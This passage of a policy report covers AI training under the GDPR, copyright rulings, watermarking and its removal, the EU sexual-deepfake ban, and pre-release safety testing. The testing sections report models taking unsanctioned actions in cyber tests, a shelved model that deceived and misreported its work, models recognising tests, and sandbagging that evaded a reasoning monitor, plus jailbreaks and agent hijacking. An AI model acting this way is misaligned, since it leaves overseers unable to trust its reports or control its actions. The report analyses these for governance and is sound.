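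The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example. Using the data must also be necessary, so a developer that could achieve the same result with less personal data, or none, must use less or none. Finally, the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's. This depends partly on what people could reasonably expect when they put something online, and a sentence in a privacy policy isn't enough to establish what they could expect.

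A developer can improve its legal position by adding safeguards beyond those the law requires. The EDPB's suggestions include replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, skipping websites that object to scraping, offering an unconditional opt-out, and waiting between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to object. The opinion also softens the duty to state a purpose. A developer that doesn't yet know how people will use its model should still describe the type of model, its expected functions and whatever is known about its deployment.

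#### What if the training was unlawful?

An authority can fine the developer, order it to delete some or all of the dataset, or, if proportionate, order it to delete the model. The effect on later use depends on who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data:

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The developer runs a model that contains the data | The unlawful training may make this use unlawful too |
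| Another company runs it | That company must show that it made an appropriate check of how the developer trained the model |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone deployed it | The GDPR does not cover the model's operation, though the developer can still face penalties for the training |

The retailer with the CV tool may therefore have to ask where the model's training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. How much it has to check depends on the risk. In practice, it can find out very little about the data, since even builders don't receive a full account of how the maker obtained it. The retailer can look for published findings of violations, but there are hardly any.

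### Enforcement since the opinion

The most important finding came from Italy's data protection authority, which fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). A court in Rome annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court decided only that the authority lacked jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the enforcement record as "a lot of noise" and one fine, which was overturned.

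Italy has continued to act against chatbots. It restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek's use of Italian users' data in early 2025, and in July 2026 it fined Character.AI's maker €158,000. The fine was for an inadequate privacy notice, a late impact assessment and weak protection of minors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. An ordinary website operator could commit the same violations, and the authority could prove them without determining what the model's parameters contained.

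The clearest ruling on training itself favoured a developer. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis, noting that users could object. However, the decision came in urgent proceedings, and unlike most scrapers, Meta could notify the users whose posts it collected.

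### Changing the GDPR to fit

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR itself. Member states disagreed about the proposal for months. A Council draft dropped the clause in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October restored it.

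Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the clause would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI. The balancing test and the right to object would remain. Sensitive data, such as health information, could appear in training data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs.

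None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which the EU institutions must negotiate.

The argument for the clause is that it would provide legal certainty. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that doubt about the legal basis has held back AI development in Europe. According to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor thought the clause was unnecessary, but wanted more transparency and a clear right to object if it stayed.

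noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation". It argues that companies could use data people entered decades ago, and that the largest would gain most because they already hold so much of it. noyb goes too far in describing such processing as automatically lawful, since Cornelißen's account of the text retains the balancing test. But its complaint about the safeguards is harder to answer. It points out that the right to object would apply even if the clause did not mention it. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* adds that the right becomes largely theoretical after training, because nobody has an obvious way to take one person's contribution back out.

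### Copyright and the opt-out

Training requires copying works into a dataset, and copyright law normally requires permission to copy. A 2019 EU directive made an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has opted out by reserving the right. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception with no opt-out.

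The usual tool for opting out is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner does not want scraped. It covers only the copies on that site, although copyright protects the work wherever it appears. Suppose a songwriter blocks scrapers on her own site, but 39 lyrics sites that allow scraping also carry her song. A developer that obeys every robots.txt file will still collect the song 39 times, which makes the model more likely to memorise it. An opt-out also comes too late for models that have already trained on the song.

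#### The Code of Practice

The copyright policy that the AI Act requires of model makers must cover these opt-outs. Makers that sign the Code's copyright chapter promise to:

- put that policy in writing and assign responsibility for it
- collect only lawfully accessible material, without getting around paywalls or scraping recognised piracy sites
- obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable reservations
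- take proportionate steps to prevent outputs that infringe copyright, and forbid infringing uses in their terms
- give copyright owners a contact point for complaints.

Most of this concerns how a company behaves, so the company can comply without knowing what is in the model's parameters. It is less certain that the company can keep the promise about outputs, because a filter can recognise exact lyrics more easily than a close imitation of a melody.

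#### The public summary

The public summary of training content follows a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. It covers the types and approximate amounts of data, the main datasets, and whether the maker used scraped, licensed, user or synthetic data. For scraped material, the maker lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. Makers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the summary.

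If a maker scraped five million domains, the summary would name 500,000. That list would probably include a newspaper's site but not the songwriter's own, and it would not identify individual works. The summary helps large publishers decide whether to negotiate or sue, but it is much less useful to individuals.

### Does a model contain copies?

Two courts reached apparently opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

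In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models' parameters contained the lyrics and that this counted as copying. It accepted that the text and data mining exception can cover copies made to prepare a training dataset, but held that it doesn't cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them there goes beyond analysis. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rejecting the argument that users had produced them.

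In the London case *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that training had happened in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court disagreed because the model had never stored the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over outputs that showed its watermarks.

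The decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had seen the model reproduce the songs in its output. Getty did not try to prove that the model contained its photographs, arguing instead that a model could be an infringing copy without containing any work. Both rulings are compatible with the technical evidence, which suggests that a model can contain some works and not others. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of the first *Harry Potter* book, but little of most other books they tested.

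#### Later decisions

The Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court found infringement at four stages: training in the United States, memorisation in the model, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The court compared a model to an MP3 file, which discards some of a recording but still holds the song. It also applied US law to the American training and found no exception that protected Suno, which had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* (The Munich Eye) adds that the order bans outputs that closely imitate six songs.

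If memorisation counts as copying, a company that downloads an open-weight model onto a server in Germany may be copying songs without knowing it. This could apply to the builder of the CV tool, even though its product never outputs lyrics.

Higher courts may change all this. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*), and there seems to have been no judgment by early December. The court can't decide in this appeal whether training in Britain would infringe, because Getty abandoned that claim. At the EU's top court, an adviser has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that reproduce news articles (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). The judges don't have to follow the adviser's opinion, but their ruling will bind courts in every member state, including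 Germany.

### Fair use in the United States

US law has no opt-out for training. A court decides whether copying was "fair use" by weighing four factors, including how far the new use differs from the original and whether it harms the market for the work. Three trial court rulings from 2025 have shaped the debate:

| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Not fair use | Ross used legal summaries to build a competing legal search tool, which wasn't generative |
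| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Training was fair use; keeping a library of pirated books was not | Training was highly transformative, but that did not excuse the piracy |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Fair use | The authors had too little evidence of harm to their market |

The judge in *Kadrey* stressed that better evidence that a model might flood the market with competing books could produce the opposite result. The judge in *Bartz* found that argument unconvincing. *Ross* was the first of the three cases to reach an appeals court.

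Anthropic settled *Bartz* in September 2025, before a trial over the pirated library. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave preliminary approval that month. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement to July 2026, which may refer to a later stage of approval.

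The settlement did not require Anthropic to destroy any model, and it set no rule for other companies. But it did make ignoring the source of the data expensive. Buying the books for $20 each would have cost under $10 million, far less than the settlement.

### Which duties can a developer meet?

| Rule | How it has fared |
|---|---|
| Obtain material lawfully | Held. Courts in Munich and California both penalised developers' methods of obtaining works |
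| Have a legal basis and a stated purpose | Reinterpreted. Legitimate interest and a general description may be enough |
| Use minimal data | Partly workable. Developers can filter pages and mask names before training |
| Respect objections and opt-outs | Workable before training, on sites the owner controls |
| Keep data accurate and correct it | No reliable method inside the model |
| Erase data on request | Workable for the dataset. For the model, only retraining is certain |
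| Don't keep copies of protected works | Courts differ, and developers cannot check every work |

The rules that work mostly apply before training, so regulators could get more from them by focusing on that period. A realistic remedy for the woman with the forum post could come in stages. The developer would immediately filter the chatbot's answers, then delete the post from its dataset and add it to a permanent exclusion list for later training runs. The next model trained from scratch would not contain her bankruptcy, but a new version fine-tuned from the old model still would. If the developer had released the old model's parameters, it could not recall the copies.

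## What new rules did AI-generated content need?

Privacy and copyright disputes mostly concern what developers put into a model. The images, voices and text it produces can also do harm, often long after they have left the system.

Suppose somebody uses a voice app to fake a recording of a mayor admitting to taking a bribe, and posts it the night before an election. The practices built for scoring systems are little help. An auditor can compare a hiring tool's decisions across groups, but the voice app made no decision about anyone and produced what its user wanted. Its developer can monitor the app but not the phones people hear the recording on. The mayor isn't a customer or an applicant, so no impact assessment would have listed him. The same recording might be harmless in a comedy programme that introduced it as a fake.

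Lawmakers have therefore mostly tried to make information about its origin travel with the content.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. It can also record the file's origin, and the main standard for doing so comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. Under this standard, the voice app calculates a short code, called a hash, from the recording. It then writes a statement that AI made the recording and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody edits the recording, it no longer matches the signed hash.

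This works well as long as the metadata stays attached, but screenshots and re-recordings don't preserve it, and many platforms strip it from uploads. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it.

The lack of a provenance record proves nothing about a file, and a valid record proves only who signed it. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign an image it had not taken.

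### Watermarks in images and sound

A watermark is part of the content itself. To add one, software slightly changes many pixels or sound samples in a pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern runs through the whole file, it can survive compression, cropping or a screenshot.

Deliberate attacks are much harder for watermarks to survive. Shamshad and colleagues (2025) won a competition by removing 95.7% of the watermarks from a set of images with little loss of quality. Wen and colleagues (2025) tried 22 kinds of attack on nine audio watermarks, and none withstood them all. The watermarks tested were mostly published research methods, and those from companies that keep their detectors secret may do better. An attacker can also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look fake, which a politician could use to discredit an incriminating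 picture.

### Watermarks in text

To watermark text, which has no pixels to adjust, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) proposed making the model favour certain words. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary in half, then makes the words in one half slightly more likely. The split changes at every step, so readers see no pattern. A detector with the key counts how many words came from the favoured halves.

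In unmarked text, about 50% of the words will be favoured ones. Suppose the watermark raises this to 70%:

| Text | Favoured words | Chance of a count this high in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unchanged | 140 | 1 in 130 million |
| 20 words, unchanged | 14 | 6% |
| 200 words, half of them reworded | 120 | 0.3% |

The first result is close to proof. The second is useless because a short text gives the detector too little to count. The third is weaker than it looks because a university that checked 10,000 honest essays against that threshold would wrongly accuse about 28 students. The method also fails where the model has little choice of words, as in a line of code or the name of a capital city.

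### Detectors that need no mark

Forensic detectors look for traces that AI systems leave by accident, so they can be used on unmarked content. They often fail on content unlike their training examples. Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, and found that scores on a standard performance measure were 45% to 50% lower than on older tests. Some text detectors do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that one commercial product made almost no mistakes on longer passages.

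In the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the independent experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) judged forensic detection too immature to meet the EU's legal standard. They made such detectors optional and based the code on marking content instead.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its main duties fall on two groups:

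| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable |
| Deployer that makes a deepfake | Disclose that AI generated or altered it |
| Deployer that publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility |

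The AI Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Obviously satirical or artistic works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the marking duty doesn't cover standard editing help or changes that leave the user's material substantially the same. A spelling checker therefore doesn't have to watermark a letter.

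Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The other duties had no such grace period, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines for breaking the marking rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

#### The code on marking and labelling

Companies can show that they comply by following the code that Bontcheva and colleagues wrote, which is separate from the code for general-purpose models. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). xAI isn't on the Commission's list. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate.

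Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that no single technique meets all the Act's requirements, so the code generally asks for both signed metadata and a watermark. OpenAI already combines C2PA metadata with Google's SynthID watermark, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens, which includes most social media posts and many chatbot answers, doesn't need a watermark.

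Signatories must also offer a detection tool, usually for free. They may restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because its results can mislead. By 2 February 2027, they must adopt a way for different companies' detection tools to work together. Until then, a journalist checking the mayor's recording may have to try one company's tool after another.

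The code's weakest point is that it sets no minimum score for the tests it requires. Signatories must test their marks against compression, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attack, but they use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. If a company reports that its text watermark survives 60% of paraphrases, a regulator has no agreed figure to compare that with.

### China and California

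China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Required, including in longer text | Required in file metadata; watermarks encouraged | Required in images, video and audio from systems with over a million monthly users |
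| Visible labels | Deployers label deepfakes and some published text | Providers label content that could confuse the public | Providers must offer users the option |
| Platforms | The code encourages them to preserve marks | Must look for marks and label content | Large ones must show users existing origin data from January 2027 |

China's rules for platforms go furthest. They require platforms to label an upload as AI-generated if its metadata shows that AI made it, as possibly AI-generated if there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds other traces of AI. The last label could identify fakes whose makers removed the metadata, but it relies on detectors and will sometimes be applied to genuine recordings.

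### Model maker, app and platform

The company that makes the voice model can build in a watermark once for every app that uses the model, but Article 50 puts the marking duty on the provider of the finished app. The code encourages model makers to supply watermarks and detectors, and lets app providers rely on them, but the app provider remains responsible if the mark doesn't work. This division is reasonable when the app runs on the model maker's servers. It is weaker for open-weight models, because a user who runs one privately can often switch the marking off.

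The person who posts the recording may have no duty to label it in the EU. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a campaign consultant would have to label the fake but a private prankster probably would not. Without a label, listeners would depend on the hidden mark, which helps only if the platform keeps it and shows them what it means. Article 50 doesn't require platforms to do either, although the Digital Services Act, the EU's separate law on online services, requires the largest ones to reduce serious risks.

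This is the biggest gap in the European rules, because most people will never upload a recording to a detection tool. California's approach seems the best way to fill it, because a platform that only has to display existing marks doesn't need to guess which unmarked recordings are fake.

### Do labels change what people believe?

An AI label may reduce trust in both true and false content. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether or not AI had written them. Labelling a headline as false lowered its rating three times as much.

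Labels seem to do less against persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos of somebody confessing to wrongdoing. Many viewers still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, even when they had been given a specific warning about the video and believed it.

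Labelling some content also affects how people see unlabelled content. In a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe, Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) found that AI labels made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabelled, human-made images. If unlabelled fakes gain credibility in the same way, a forger who strips the marks from the mayor's recording could be more readily believed because others label their AI content.

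These experiments used unfamiliar labels, and people may learn to read them better. But a label shows only how someone made a recording, while a voter who hears the mayor's supposed confession wants to know whether he said it.

### The ban on nudification

For some images, a label is no remedy even if everyone understands it. A woman whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her is humiliated whether or not they know it is fake.

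In late December 2025, xAI gave its chatbot Grok new picture-editing features on the social network X, and users began posting sexualised fakes of women and girls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that authorities almost immediately opened investigations under the Digital Services Act and the GDPR. Elon Musk controlled the model, the chatbot and the platform, so nobody could blame another company in the chain.

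The EU was already amending the AI Act to postpone its high-risk rules. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the member states' common position unless it included a ban on sexual deepfakes, according to *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The final law added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

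Providers break the rules if they sell a system intended to make such material, or if they lack adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, obtainable without significant technical modification. This second test departs from the Act's usual reliance on intended purpose, so a general image editor can fall under the ban even if its provider never mentions nudity. A sentence in the terms of service is unlikely to be an adequate safeguard. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggest measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and responding to reports of abuse.

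The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had asked for mandatory consent and continuous monitoring, but warned against over-regulating open-source AI. The recitals partly meet that concern, because the duties they describe for dealing with misuse take into account how a provider releases its system.

The ban on intimate images doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly naked adults if their intimate parts are hidden, although many of the images in the Grok scandal that led to the ban showed women in bikinis or underwear. The ban on use also applies only to deployers, so if a teenager made a nude picture of a classmate at home, criminal law would normally apply instead.

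The other prohibition makes it difficult for providers to test their safeguards. Testers have to try to defeat the safeguards, and if they succeed, they could produce illegal images of children. The regulation allows such testing where national law provides a defence for it. In a country without such a defence, the tester could be committing a crime.

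## What can testing before release show?

The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes requires providers to anticipate what users could make an image generator do. Developers of the most capable language models have more to anticipate, including whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. They run many of their tests in the weeks before release, while they can still change the model, add safeguards or withhold it.

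Testing a predictive system before use is comparatively simple. Suppose a bank tests its credit model on 2,000 past loans that it kept out of the training data, and the model misclassifies 10% of them. The 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the bank can expect an error rate between 8.7% and 11.3% in use, as long as new borrowers resemble those in the test.

Before release, the developer of a general-purpose model has no representative sample of the tasks users will bring to it. Suppose the model makes a serious mistake in 1% of programming tasks and 10% of medical questions. Its overall error rate is 1.9% if nine in ten requests are about programming and the rest are medical, but 5.5% if they are evenly split. The developer doesn't know the split in advance, and some requests will fit neither group. The average also matters little when the danger is one user who deliberately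 looks for the worst the model can do.

OpenAI ran something close to a held-out test before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It simulated the model's work on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and looked for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about 53% fewer serious flags than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI cautions that outside customers' work differs from its own, so the result is better evidence about internal use. Many of the card's other tests use deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates don't predict what ordinary users will see.

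### From a threat to a release decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would make attacks on hospitals' computers much easier. The developer begins with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm, what resources they have, and which step currently stops them. A criminal gang, for example, can already write convincing emails but may be unable to find new flaws in well-maintained software. The testers should therefore concentrate on whether the model can help find such flaws.

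Capability tests are tasks with a checkable result, such as breaking into a copy of a program and retrieving hidden text. Testers often use a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Anthropic used such a "helpful only" version in some of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

A model that fails may only have lacked the right tools or enough attempts. Capability elicitation means trying to draw out the most it can do, by improving the prompt, adding software, fine-tuning it or letting it reason for longer. Suppose the model breaks into the program in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is:

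1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

A tester who tried once would probably have recorded a failure, while the gang could easily try 20 times.

Capability tests only cover tasks that somebody thought to include. In red-teaming, people or other AI models act as attackers and look for harmful behaviour without a fixed list of tasks. The developer also has to test its safeguards, including the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and the separate software that blocks them. To do this, testers try to write "jailbreaks", prompts that get around these protections.

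The developer then compares the results with a threshold it set in advance. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

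Even a detailed threshold needs interpretation, because somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many". The developer must then choose whether to release the model, restrict it to certain customers, delay it to improve the safeguards, retrain it or abandon it.

### What the EU's code requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice turns most of these steps into commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories must write a framework for managing those risks and always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also report each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, normally before release, and protect the model from theft.

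According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the chapter requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, guard against the model deceiving its testers, and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A company that expects attackers to fine-tune its model therefore can't rely on typing a few prompts into a chat window to test it.

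Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. METR (2025) published a template framework based on the code, with a section on how a company might justify the safety comparison. The second exception saves work on minor updates, but a company could misjudge which updates are minor.

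The chapter in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers only models, not AI systems, though signatories must consider the software around a model and the computing power available to its users. The main weakness is that each company defines its own risk tiers and decides which are acceptable. The AI Office can question those choices, but two companies could follow the same procedure, get the same test results, and reach different decisions.

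### What the companies promise

Leading developers wrote voluntary frameworks before the law required any. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities and links them to safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to assign each model an "AI Safety Level" that determined the required protections. Since February 2026, the company must still report whether a model crosses its thresholds, but it puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which it publishes in regular reports. An overall judgement suits ambiguous evidence better than a fixed threshold does, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company broke a promise.

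The companies can rewrite these frameworks whenever they like. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, although the EU's code, published three months later, listed harmful manipulation as one of its four risks. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause means that the least careful developer can weaken everyone's standards, though it is understandable, since one company's restraint achieves little if customers can get the same capability elsewhere.

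OpenAI now has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU's code and California's law. Its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic also has a compliance framework, which counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. Its voluntary policy uses the term for much larger harms, such as threats to humanity's existence.

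### What government institutes test

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models from leading developers, mostly under voluntary agreements. Both examine whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. The British institute also studies loss of control and the strength of safeguards. In December 2025 it reported finding jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in every system it had tested. Its experts took ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

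Outside testers can find what a developer missed. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. An attacker could have combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent to take over a user's session, and this attack worked about half the time.

Tests can also cause harm. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. These actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

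### Three decisions in 2026

#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but offered the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. In tests, it had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. *Overview*, a summary of the card, says the model succeeded in 84% of attempts in a test of attacks on Firefox, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

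Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Its assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Anthropic reported the hacking results in a separate section. The hacking ability that led it to restrict the release therefore fell largely outside the policy it had written for such decisions. To its credit, the company acted on the evidence anyway, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy and can't be sure that it would do the same again.

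#### GPT-6 Astra

Testing changed the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model, and it paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included the answers (contamination), so it built a new version with 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the company's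 first model to reach the Critical threshold.

Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating demands stronger safeguards but does not forbid release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and added software that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop them. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with these results:

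| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak prompts asking for hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked planted targets outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Followed harmful hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

These are large improvements, but a refusal rate of 91.5% still leaves a determined attacker with a good chance of success. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 59%. For Sol, that chance would be over 99%. OpenAI therefore needs the blocking software and the account checks as well as the refusals.

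#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was too willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

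Both evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, whereas the Critical threshold concerns what it can do. OpenAI released a model with dangerous abilities because it trusted the model's behaviour and the safeguards, and weeks later it shelved a successor whose behaviour it trusted less. Giving behaviour more weight than ability is sensible, because a company can limit who uses a hacking ability, but a model that misreports its own work is harder for every customer to supervise. As with bias audits, a good result for one version doesn't apply to the next.

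OpenAI chose not to release Astra 6.1, although it had a commercial reason to do so. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for that decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company short of money might choose differently on the same results, and whether anyone could overrule it depends on regulators' powers.

### Why a good result can mislead

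#### The test may measure something else

A score can mean less than it seems to because of contamination or because the test has become too easy. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective tests, so the company relied more on trends and its staff's impressions. Late in the process, it also found mistakes that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

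Many tests are poorly designed. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Ren and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with a model's general ability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

#### The model may recognise the test

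Unlike a credit model processing loan applications, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at telling them apart, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

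A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, the model could escape detection by software that read its reasoning. OpenAI saw this only when it pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the result doesn't show that Astra hides abilities without being told to. But it weakens the argument that testers would notice if a model did so. More realistic tests help, as do methods that examine a model's internal calculations instead of its words.

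#### The testers may run out of time

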